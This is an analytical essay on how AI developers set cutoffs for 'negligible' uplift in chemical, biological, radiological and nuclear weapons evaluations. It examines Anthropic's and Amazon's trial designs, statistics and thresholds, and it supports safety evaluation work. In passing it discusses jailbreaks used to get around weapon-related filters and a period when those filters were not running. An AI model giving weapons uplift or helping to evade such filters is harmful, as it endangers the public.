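# When Is an AI System's Contribution to Harm Negligible? Setting Thresholds for Marginal Uplift

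## What uplift is, and what a cutoff for negligible uplift decides

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Evaluators often find that a model helps a little, so that someone using it writes a somewhat better plan than someone with only a search engine. The company then has to decide whether this small amount of help calls for safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, restricted access or a delayed release. If it thinks the help is too small to matter, it reports that the model gives "no meaningful uplift".

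Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system compared with what they could achieve without it. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds relative to a stated baseline, which is the situation the evaluator compares the system with. Developers choose different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. A fixed baseline stays at one date, while a moving baseline is updated as new models appear. Many evaluations have no proper baseline, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

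A de minimis threshold is a level below which a rule treats a contribution as too small to count. British nuclear regulation has something close to one, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites as a model. A member of the public's yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

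AI companies mostly use adjectives instead. OpenAI looks for "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Anthropic asks whether a model would "significantly help" them. Uplift that meets such a description is material uplift, meaning it is large enough to require a response. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls the companies' thresholds ad hoc and thinly justified. It gives the example of Anthropic, which conceded in April 2026 that on a literal reading of its own wording about novel weapons, "many models already" give significant help. Anthropic thought the literal reading missed the risk it cared about, and said it would probably revise the text.

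In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno writes that a skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno says evaluators should ask what risk a model adds to the tools a particular actor already has. Good advice may bring a novice who also lacks materials no nearer to a weapon, but it may be all that a well-equipped laboratory missing one skill needs. Asking about added risk is better than asking whether the model can do something impressive, but Musheno doesn't put a number on "materially" either.

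### How a trial measures uplift

The most direct evidence comes from an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign participants to groups and give every group the same task. The control group uses ordinary resources such as web search, and the assisted group also has the model. Random assignment tends to even out differences in skill and motivation between the groups, so the researchers can attribute the remaining difference in results to the model. They can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the task is a proxy, such as writing a plan that experts score.

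Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommend a further condition in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers cannot tell a person who works well with the model from one who merely copies out its answer. For the result they propose a ratio:

U = score with AI ÷ score without AI

A ratio of 1 means no uplift and a ratio of 2 means that the model doubled the score.

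A trial can go wrong even with random assignment. Control participants may use a chatbot without reporting it, or the developer may update the model partway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers both problems and offers a template for reporting how much access to a specific system changed a specific outcome, in which population and task, compared with what alternative, over what period, and with how much uncertainty. A finding reported only as "no meaningful uplift" omits nearly all of these details.

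### From a ratio to an amount of harm

The ratio has no units, so researchers can compare it across tasks that they score differently. But it is misleading for deciding whether uplift is negligible. Koessler and colleagues argue that a threshold should state the increase in risk in absolute terms. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in both death tolls would add far more deaths from heart attacks.

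The conversion is short. Anterola and colleagues take the expected harm from a type of attack to be the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. The AI's contribution is that product with AI minus the same product without it. If the model changes only the chance of success, multiplying it by the uplift ratio, the subtraction leaves:

added harm = attempts × baseline success rate × (uplift ratio − 1) × harm per success

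As an example with invented numbers, suppose that malicious groups make 5 attempts a year, that 0.2% of attempts succeed without AI, and that each success kills 100,000 people. That gives 1,000 expected deaths a year without AI. In practice, it means a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and no deaths in most years. The table varies the other assumptions but keeps deaths per success at 100,000.

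| Invented case | Attempts a year | Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Uplift ratio | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small uplift | 5 | 0.2% | 0.22% | 1.1 | 100 |
| Large uplift | 5 | 0.2% | 0.56% | 2.8 | 1,800 |
| Large uplift, much harder attack | 5 | 0.002% | 0.0056% | 2.8 | 18 |
| Impossible without AI | 5 | 0 | 0.01% | infinite | 50 |
| Small uplift that attracts more attackers | 5, rising to 10 | 0.2% | 0.22% | 1.1 | 1,200 |

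The 2.8 is Anthropic's cutoff from a weapons-planning trial in 2025. A ratio of 2.8 on the much harder attack adds fewer than a fifth as many deaths as a ratio of 1.1 on the easier one. When the task is impossible without AI, the ratio breaks down because its denominator is zero, and one has to subtract the two success rates instead. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. That seems right as a reason to look harder, but an infinite ratio is an unreliable measure of harm. In this example, AI adds half as many deaths where the ratio is infinite as where it is 1.1.

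The last row shows the effect of a change in the number of attempts, which the formula leaves out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker separately, because AI may draw in people who would not otherwise have tried and may let each attacker try more often. If attempts double, a 1.1-fold uplift adds 1,200 expected deaths instead of 100. An uplift trial cannot detect an increase in attempts, because the researchers tell every participant to make an attempt.

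The formula also needs a ratio of real success rates, but a trial yields a ratio of scores on a proxy task. An attack has several stages, and Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the stages to get the chance of completing it. Better written plans may do little for stages that depend on materials or practical skill. In biology, nobody can check the estimate against history either, because successful sophisticated attacks are practically unknown, so Anterola and colleagues decline to propose a numerical threshold there. The formula therefore will not produce a trustworthy death toll, but it does require anyone who calls 1.1-fold uplift negligible to take a view on the other three factors.

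### Four reasons for ignoring a small contribution

Someone might decide not to act on the model with 1.1-fold uplift, which adds 100 deaths, because the harm is trivial, because nobody can measure the effect, because the burdens of acting would outweigh the benefits, or because the developer is not to blame. People use "negligible" for all four reasons, but the reasons support different cutoffs, and this model falls below some of them and above others.

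The cutoff for trivial uplift should be set in units of harm. The invented model adds a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators across industries and countries accept a yearly chance of between one in a million and one in 100 billion for an accident that kills 1,000 people. The model's added risk is far above all of these limits, even though a 10% improvement sounds small. A cutoff for each model would still not determine how much risk many models should be allowed to add together.

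A cutoff based on what can be measured depends on the size of the trial. To have the conventional 80% chance of telling a success rate of 0.22% from one of 0.2%, researchers would need roughly 800,000 people in each group. Real trials are much smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate the public ones, and where companies disclosed group sizes, some groups had eight or ten people. Their table lists one uplift ratio of 1.7 as "not significant", but on the invented figures, 1.7-fold uplift would mean 700 more deaths a year. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 assisted participants as a starting point for detecting uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but with exactly 100 there is still a 37% chance of seeing no case of it.

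This is the weakest of the four reasons. If the cutoff is the smallest uplift a trial can detect, a smaller trial raises it, so a company could make more uplift "negligible" by recruiting fewer people. But a large enough trial will detect differences too small to matter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) defines a "substantial" increase in risk as more than a detectable one and warns against treating every statistically significant effect as intolerable.

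If the cutoff depends on cost, uplift can be judged negligible only in relation to a particular safeguard. In British safety law, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, an operator must keep reducing a risk in the middle range until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter costs $10 million a year and prevents half of the 100 added deaths, or $200,000 per death prevented. Withholding the model from everybody might prevent all 100 but cost society $10 billion a year in lost benefits, or $100 million per death prevented. The same 1.1-fold uplift is then well above the cutoff for the filter and probably below the cutoff for withholding the model.

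Blame depends on the developer's relation to the harm. Lawyers ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. Koessler and colleagues consider that test too broad on its own because it covers a tremendous number of activities that contribute marginally to some harm, such as supplying electricity that criminals use. They suggest limiting thresholds to fairly direct effects, and they think the case for holding AI companies to them is strongest where a single event could do large-scale harm and no later developer could be held responsible for it. A cutoff based on blame may therefore excuse a large contribution that leads to harm only through many other people's actions, but catch a smaller, more direct one. Excusing the developer does not prevent the 100 deaths, so a regulator who accepts the excuse may still want the filter.

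### Clearing a dangerous model and restricting a harmless one

Wherever evaluators set the cutoff, they will sometimes clear a dangerous model (a false negative) or restrict a harmless one (a false positive). With a given amount of evidence, moving the cutoff to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

Clearing a dangerous model and restricting a safe one are rarely equally harmful. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, restricting it makes sense when p times the harm of a wrongful clearance exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a wrongful restriction. If a wrongful clearance is 99 times as harmful, the evaluator should restrict the model at any probability above 1%. The harm of a wrongful clearance depends heavily on whether the company can undo it. As Raman and colleagues point out, a company can withdraw a model hosted on its own servers, but it cannot effectively recall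 one whose weights it has published. A wrongful restriction may also leave systems open to attack, because, as Musheno notes, the skills that let a model break into software also help defenders repair it.

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that uplift research should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, which guards mainly against false positives. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. They also want researchers to run equivalence tests instead of offering "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Before the trial, researchers set an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference they would treat as negligible, and they then have to show that the effect lies within it. Suppose the margin is a ratio of 1.5 and the trial's estimate is 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.1. An ordinary test would find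 no significant uplift because the range includes 1, but the model would not pass the equivalence test because the range extends above 1.5.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by contrast, recommends requiring p < 0.005 before anyone announces a new effect of AI. This is ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. The standard is reasonable for claims that AI has some effect. It becomes a problem if a company treats a failure to reach 0.005 as evidence that uplift is negligible, because at a given sample size the stricter test misses more real uplift.

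How cautious the cutoff should be also depends on what happens to a model that falls below it. A screening threshold determines only which models are examined further. A false alarm leads to just one more round of tests, so the threshold can be low, and Raman and colleagues would let even small detected uplift trigger a deeper search. A rule-out threshold is a test result below which the evaluator concludes that the dangerous capability is absent, and it's possible that nobody will check again after that. Raman and colleagues let developers compare either the average uplift or the upper end of its plausible range with the threshold, but ruling out a danger requires using the upper end.

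None of this determines what the cutoff should be. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold ratio as their example of the smallest effect a trial should be able to detect. Using the invented figures, a model with 4.9-fold uplift, just below that ratio, would add 3,900 expected deaths a year, or 39 for the much harder attack in the table.

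## Anthropic's 2025 weapons-planning trial and its 2.8-fold cutoff

In May 2025 Anthropic put a number on acceptable uplift while deciding whether two models it was about to release, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, needed stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include filters that block answers about biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Under Anthropic's policy, a model needs them if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models quantifies this standard, stating that uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep risk "at acceptable levels" and uplift of 5-fold or more would create "significant additional risk".

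The ratio came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The assisted groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. People with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70-fold, and people with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, an uplift of 2.53-fold. Deloitte had updated its rubric since Anthropic tested the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose uplift on the new rubric was 1.53-fold.

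These percentages are shares of the available marks, not chances of success. Every participant made critical errors, though *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic's later account of the trial, reports that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer. If a single critical error is enough to make a plan fail, both groups had a success rate of zero, and the trial gives no ratio of success rates to put into the added-harm formula.

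### Where the cutoffs came from

Anthropic attributes the two cutoffs to a "threat analysis". Elsewhere in the system card, it says it estimates how often the whole process of making a weapon would succeed with and without an AI model. It is unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and its best estimates rely on a "probabilistic model". The card gives neither the inputs to this probabilistic model nor the amount of harm Anthropic considers acceptable, so an outsider can't tell why the cutoff is 2.8 rather than 2 or 4.

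Anthropic describes written plans as much weaker proxies for real-world scenarios, but says it adopted "a similar uplift threshold" to be conservative. This one clue suggests that the cutoffs began as ratios of real-world success and that Anthropic then applied them to rubric scores.

The closest published reasoning is in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It estimates how much an AI system would add to the risk of an epidemic started by one to five people acting alone. The report shows what a derivation of Anthropic's numbers would need, but it can't be their published source because it cites a government document from July 2025, two months after the system card.

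Righetti multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the relevant education and money
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who could also get past practical obstacles such as detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths if it does

In the main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work from about 1% to 11%, and also helps people write satisfactory attack plans. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti's 90% range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave a median increase from 0.1% to 0.6%.

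Righetti's cutoffs use different units from Anthropic's, with a difference of ten percentage points for laboratory work and an average score of 7 out of 9 from a panel of judges for attack plans. But the 2.8-fold cutoff can be roughly tested against the baseline of 2,000 deaths a year. If risk rose by the same factor as scores, 2.8-fold uplift would add 3,600 expected deaths a year, and 5-fold would add 8,000. Righetti values 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion, so the "acceptable" level would cost around $30 billion a year. For 2.8-fold uplift to add fewer than 100 deaths a year, the baseline would have to be below 56.

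Anthropic may have assumed a much lower baseline. It may also have assumed that a plan scoring 2.8 times as high raises the chance of a successful attack by far less than 2.8 times, which seems likely. Safeguards would also lower the figure, since Righetti's estimates leave them out. Any of these could make the cutoff reasonable, but a reader would need to know which ones Anthropic relied on and how heavily.

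### Why nobody could have scored 5-fold

No result in this trial could have reached the upper cutoff of 5-fold. The control group scored 25%, so even if everyone with Opus 4 had written a perfect plan and scored 100%, the ratio would have been 4.

Anthropic gave an alternative test for significant risk, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, but the card does not define "raw uplift". If it means the difference between the two scores, this test was also impossible to meet, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. On that reading, both tests require a control score of 20% or lower. At exactly 20%, a perfect assisted score just meets both, so perhaps Anthropic chose the two thresholds with such a control group in mind.

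The lower cutoff shifts with the control group too. Because the control group scored 25%, the Opus 4 group had to score above 70% to exceed the 2.8-fold cutoff. If the control group had scored 36%, no model could have exceeded the cutoff, however dangerous. The control group's score could rise without any manipulation, because people with only a search engine do better as search engines improve. Anthropic measures success against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2023. If the control group had better internet resources in 2025, the trial understated uplift against that baseline.

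The ratio also depends on how many easy marks the rubric contains. If Deloitte had added ten marks for things that everybody gets right, the scores would have been 35 and 73 out of 110, and the ratio would have dropped from about 2.5 to 2.1 with no change in anybody's plan.

Anthropic may have had the same difficulty in a 2024 laboratory pilot. Eight people did basic biology tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill is less of a barrier than many experts believe. The strong results also left little room for Claude to improve them.

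This weakens the claim that using the same cutoff for written plans is conservative. If few people can complete a real task without AI, a model could raise their success rate many times over, as in Righetti's scenario, where the rate among science graduates rises 11-fold. A planning trial with a control score of 25% can't show more than a 4-fold increase, because scores can't exceed 100%. An absolute standard such as 7 out of 9 avoids this limit, but on its own it doesn't account for how well people would have done without AI.

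### Whether 2.53 was really below 2.8

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was just below the cutoff. It would have been 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. In a group of 8 to 10 people, one person scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

The ratio's uncertainty depends on what "± 13%" means, which the card doesn't specify. It may be the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary around the group's average. With eight people in a group, the average then has a standard error of 13 ÷ √8, or 4.6 points. That is 18% of the control group's score and 7% of the Opus 4 group's. Combining them as √(0.18² + 0.07²) gives the ratio a standard error of about 20% and a 95% range from about 1.7 to 3.7. If ±13% is instead the 95% margin of error on each average, the range is wider.

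| Model | Average score | Uplift ratio | 95% range if ± is the standard deviation | 95% range if ± is the margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 1.1 to 2.5 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.4 to 4.4 |

For Opus 4, both ranges include 2.8. Treating the uncertainty as a probability gives a 30% to 36% chance that the model's true ratio was above the cutoff. Sonnet 4 passes on the first reading and fails on the second. Anthropic also tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released.

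Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because an error of a few points is proportionally larger for a score of 25% than for one of 63%. On the first reading, Anthropic would have needed nearly 120 people in each group for the 95% range around an observed ratio of 2.53 to fall entirely below 2.8.

### Why Opus 4 got safeguards anyway

Although 2.53 was below the cutoff, Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3" and released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards as "a precautionary, provisional action". It released Sonnet 4 with the ordinary safeguards. The Opus 4 decision fits the purpose of a rule-out test, which a harmless model can fail.

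The other evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days and noted substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also that the model made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. The model beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the cutoff of 27.

Anthropic also had the models carry out two long virology tasks on their own. It decided in advance that a score below 50% would rule out dangerous capability, a score above 80% would establish it, and a score in between would call for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%, which did not rule out dangerous capability, but Anthropic noted that both scores were below 80% and kept the model under the ordinary safeguards.

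Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4, even though Opus 4 was under a rule-out threshold and Sonnet 4 was over one. Both decisions look defensible, since the specialists saw no increase in harm worth acting on from Sonnet 4, and its uplift in the planning trial was much smaller than Opus 4's. But Anthropic made these decisions by weighing all the evidence, and nobody could have predicted them from the cutoffs alone.

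In the planning trial, the official range of uncertainty was 2.8 to 5. Anthropic in effect extended this range downwards by treating a ratio of 2.53, but not 1.70, as too close to the 2.8 cutoff. It did not say how far the range extended, so it is unclear how it would have treated a ratio of 2.1.

Anthropic could have decided in advance to clear a model only if the upper end of the 95% range for its measured ratio was below 2.8. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, this rule would have led to the same two decisions Anthropic made. With groups of eight, a model would need a measured ratio of about 1.9 or less to pass. To clear a model with a measured ratio closer to 2.8, a company would have to recruit more people.

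### From a cutoff to an overall judgement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) estimates the risk from all of the company's models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic no longer bases its conclusion on whether a model crosses a capability threshold. The report rates the contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic applies that rating both to the risk it adds beyond that from other developers and to the risk if every developer behaved as it does.

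Anthropic argues that models under its ordinary safeguards add little risk because they can't help an attacker much. It is highly uncertain whether its more capable models cross the threshold of significant help, but it argues that their filters should stop an attacker from getting that help. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so an attacker would need a jailbreak (a way of getting around the filters) that works reliably across many questions. It knew of no such jailbreak that had become public since May 2025, though it was less confident in its safeguards against an attacker who needs only a short conversation.

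The planning trial has a much smaller role in this argument. Anthropic did not repeat it for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and reported the Opus 4 result instead. Models at least as capable as Opus 4 on automated tests now get the stricter safeguards without a trial. Anthropic runs trials only for weaker models, to find out whether they can do without those safeguards, which is a sensible use of an expensive and imprecise test.

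Anthropic's summary of results replaces each zone of doubt with a single threshold. For the planning trial, where the zone ran from 2.8-fold to 5-fold, it lists the lower edge, 2.8-fold, as the "ASL-3 threshold". For the virology tasks, where the zone ran from 50% to 80%, it lists the upper edge, 80%. The choice matters for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model that stayed under the ordinary safeguards, because its 76% on one virology task is below the listed threshold but inside the zone of doubt.

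Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company had discovered that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic used a model to search the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from its own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

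Anthropic then changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low" because it had found that a safeguard was missing and concluded that similar gaps were more likely than it had believed. It had not found that its models gave more uplift than it had thought. A cutoff for uplift would not have revealed the missing safeguard, since the trial removes safeguards on purpose. Anthropic also missed the gap in its overall assessment for the February report, which it wrote while the gap was still open.

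In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) summarises the August rating for biological risk as again low but not negligible. He considers that reasonable for now, but points out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". Anthropic has replaced an unexplained number with a category that it explains at length but does not quantify. The explanation is useful because outsiders can at least check whether the filters work, but they still can't tell how many expected deaths would move the rating up a step.

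### The dispute moves to novel weapons

Anthropic has largely stopped arguing that uplift is negligible for known weapons. It treats Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, as able to help significantly with them, and claims only that the model falls below the separate threshold for novel weapons, which are new agents that could do far more damage than known ones.

Anthropic has since reworded that threshold, as it said in April 2026 it probably would. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give such attackers significant uplift but holds that they don't meet the new wording. thezvi thinks substitution for experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He also argues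 that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because otherwise they will find reasons to release whatever they have built.

The August report also rates the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, according to a news story carried by the broker Webull. In thezvi's account, Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then releases the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall estimates are ten times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

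He thinks several of these inputs are too low. He argues that large states have attempted biological weapons more often than the first figure implies, and that accidental releases have happened before. Whether or not he is right, he can say which number he disputes and which way the total would move, which nobody could do with the 2.8-fold cutoff. However, the estimates describe the chance of a catastrophe, and judging uplift would also require an estimate of that chance without AI.

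Evidence about real attackers is also beginning to appear. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only misuse that involved its most capable models was one case of somebody copying a model's abilities. Such cases can show that people are attempting misuse, which a trial cannot, but they include only what Anthropic detected and chose to describe.

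### Warning levels below the threshold

In its decisions on both Opus 4 and novel weapons, Anthropic added protections without concluding that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. This is more likely when a threshold describes a finished weapon, because evaluators can show that a model hasn't crossed it by pointing to one step where the model still fails, while showing that it has requires evidence about nearly the whole process, which they can't ethically test. A company acting in good faith will therefore tend to conclude "not crossed", and it can choose whether to add safeguards anyway.

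One proposal is to keep those thresholds and add warning levels beneath them. Each level would concern a single bottleneck and a result the company can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task or how much an expert has to correct the model's work. The company would commit beforehand to a protective measure for each level. Partial evidence would then count in favour of acting, and a company that chose not to act would have to explain why.

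If Anthropic had set a warning level for planning at an assisted score of 50%, Opus 4, at 63%, would have triggered the safeguards automatically, and Sonnet 4, at 42%, would not. The control group's score could not have put this level out of reach, as it did with the 5-fold level. But the choice of 50% over 40% would still need justifying, because Sonnet 4 would also have triggered the safeguards at 40%. A company could also reword an intermediate level as easily as Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons. The exact number would matter less if reaching the first levels only triggered a larger trial.

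## Two 2026 trials: a ten-point cutoff and a null result

Amazon's safety framework sets its critical threshold for CBRN weapons at "material uplift" for non-experts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, noted that Amazon had not defined the term. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, set a numerical cutoff in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They treat an improvement in attack plans as material only if it covers at least 10% of the scale on which experts score the plans. Anthropic's 2.8-fold cutoff is a ratio and Amazon's is a difference, so a result can meet one and not the other.

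### How the Amazon study worked

Most of the 527 participants had taken a relevant college course but had no degree in the field. They wrote plans for fictional attacks in one of the four CBRN domains, and the researchers divided them into three groups. The control group planned for one day with a search engine, and the assisted group planned for one day with an unreleased AI model. The revision group planned with a search engine on the first day and used the model to improve the same plans on a second day. Each group had 35 to 49 people per domain.

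Gupta and colleagues measured how much the model helped people create a plan by comparing the assisted group's plans with all the first-day plans that people wrote without AI. They measured how much it helped people revise a plan by comparing each revised plan with its first draft. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used AI. The experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales, and estimated the percentage chance that each stage and the whole attack would succeed.

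In the revision comparison, nobody came back on the second day to revise a plan with only a search engine, so some of the improvement may come from the four extra hours of work. That would make the comparison more likely to show uplift.

Material uplift, by contrast, requires at least one score to rise by at least 10% of the scale, both for creating plans and for revising them. Each rise must also be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Without the correction, researchers who make 29 comparisons should expect one or two to look significant by chance.

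Only the radiological domain exceeded the cutoffs. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift for biological or nuclear plans. In the chemical domain, the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans, such as avoiding the security forces, but did not help with the science. Amazon then added training data and filters aimed at the radiological results, and reports that the model fell below the cutoffs when the company repeated the test.

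### Which cutoffs have reasons behind them

For an overall finding of uplift, a domain has to meet three more conditions as well.

| Condition | Cutoff | Reason given | Domains that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better plans than without AI | Rise of 10% of the scale, in both creating and revising | None | Radiological |
| Expert-level instruction | Experts rate at least 10% of sampled conversations as expert-level | Discussion with experts | All four |
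| Scientific or technical instruction | Over 70% of AI-assisted plans involve at least one such conversation | Discussion with experts | All four |
| Reliability | Estimated chance of success above the historical rate for that type of weapon | Data on past plots | Radiological |

The two instruction conditions made no difference to the outcome because every domain met them easily. Gupta and colleagues describe expert-level instruction as "a baseline capability, not a differentiator". The test for scientific instruction is particularly easy to pass. A conversation counts if one of the model's answers contains both an instructional word, such as "steps", and a technical word, such as "gram", so a bread recipe would count.

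The reliability cutoffs have the most evidence behind them. In a database of past plots, attackers went on to use a weapon in 214 of 387 chemical cases and 3 of 42 radiological ones, so the cutoffs are 55% and 7%. The graders gave AI-assisted chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and AI-assisted radiological plans a 23% chance. But the cutoffs apply to how good the plans are, not how much AI improved them. If the control group's radiological plans also had more than a 7% chance, they would have met the condition without AI. It is also odd that a chemical plan must be almost eight times as likely to work as a radiological one to count as reliable, just because a larger share of past chemical attackers used a weapon.

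No biological plot in the database caused 100 casualties, the goal in the study's scenario, so Gupta and colleagues used the four plots with at least ten casualties and set the cutoff at 4%. AI-assisted biological plans scored 2.6%. They would have passed if the cutoff had been the true historical rate for 100 casualties, which is zero. The verdict on biology would have been the same, since the plans also fell well short on weapon delivery, but the example shows that a reasonable-looking substitution can determine whether plans pass a cutoff.

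The cutoff for material uplift is 10% of the scale, with no stated reason. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, advises researchers to tie such a margin to something substantive, such as an energy budget, because a round number is harder to defend. For uplift, the equivalent would be a cutoff tied to an amount of harm.

### Tenfold uplift can fall below the cutoff

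A rise from 1% to 10% is tenfold uplift but falls one percentage point short of the ten-point cutoff, while a rise from 50% to 60% meets the cutoff with only 1.2-fold uplift.

This is more reasonable than it looks, because added harm depends on the difference between two success rates, and the rise from 50% to 60% does add slightly more successful attacks. Amazon's use of a difference is better in this respect than Anthropic's use of a ratio. But ten points is a lot. As an invented example, suppose malicious groups make five attempts a year and the graders' estimates are accurate. A nine-point rise then adds 0.45 successful attacks a year. That means 45 more casualties a year if each attack injures 100 people, or 45,000 more deaths a year if each kills 100,000. Under the rule, the uplift would count as immaterial in both cases.

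The ten-point cutoff was also higher than some of the average scores. The technical graders gave AI-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Since a probability can't fall below zero, neither score could have been ten points higher than the average for plans made without AI. If those plans had averaged 0.7% for weapon delivery, the model would have made delivery ten times as likely without meeting the cutoff.

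The biological plans could have reached the cutoff on other scores, since a one-point rise in accuracy or completeness is 10% of an 11-point scale. Those scores did not show material uplift either, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are less directly related to harm than the chance of success is. For rare outcomes, it would make more sense to base the cutoff on the number of attempts and the harm per success than on a fixed share of the scale.

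### Why "no material uplift" was the easier finding

Gupta and colleagues say that requiring all these conditions gives confidence that an observed improvement is not statistical noise. That is a good reason for caution before announcing uplift, but requiring every condition also makes real uplift easier to miss.

A biological plan receives 29 scores, and correcting for all of them makes an improvement harder to detect. If a single comparison would detect an improvement 80% of the time at the ordinary 5% level, the correction lowers the chance of detecting it on a given score to 37%. If the improvement must also appear in both creating and revising, and the two comparisons are independent, the chance falls to 14%. The overall chance would be higher for a model that improves many scores, because it has several chances to pass, but the corrections still make detection much less likely.

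The size condition is a further hurdle because it applies to the observed rise. If a model truly raises a score by exactly 10% of the scale, the observed rise will fall below the cutoff by chance about half the time. Across two independent comparisons, it will fall short at least once about three-quarters of the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and recommend that researchers report corrected and uncorrected results side by side. The requirement for uplift in both creating and revising is harder to defend, because an attacker needs only one. In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions for the two tasks, and they concluded that creating and revising draw on different abilities. If so, a model that helps a great deal with one task could be cleared because it doesn't help with the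 other.

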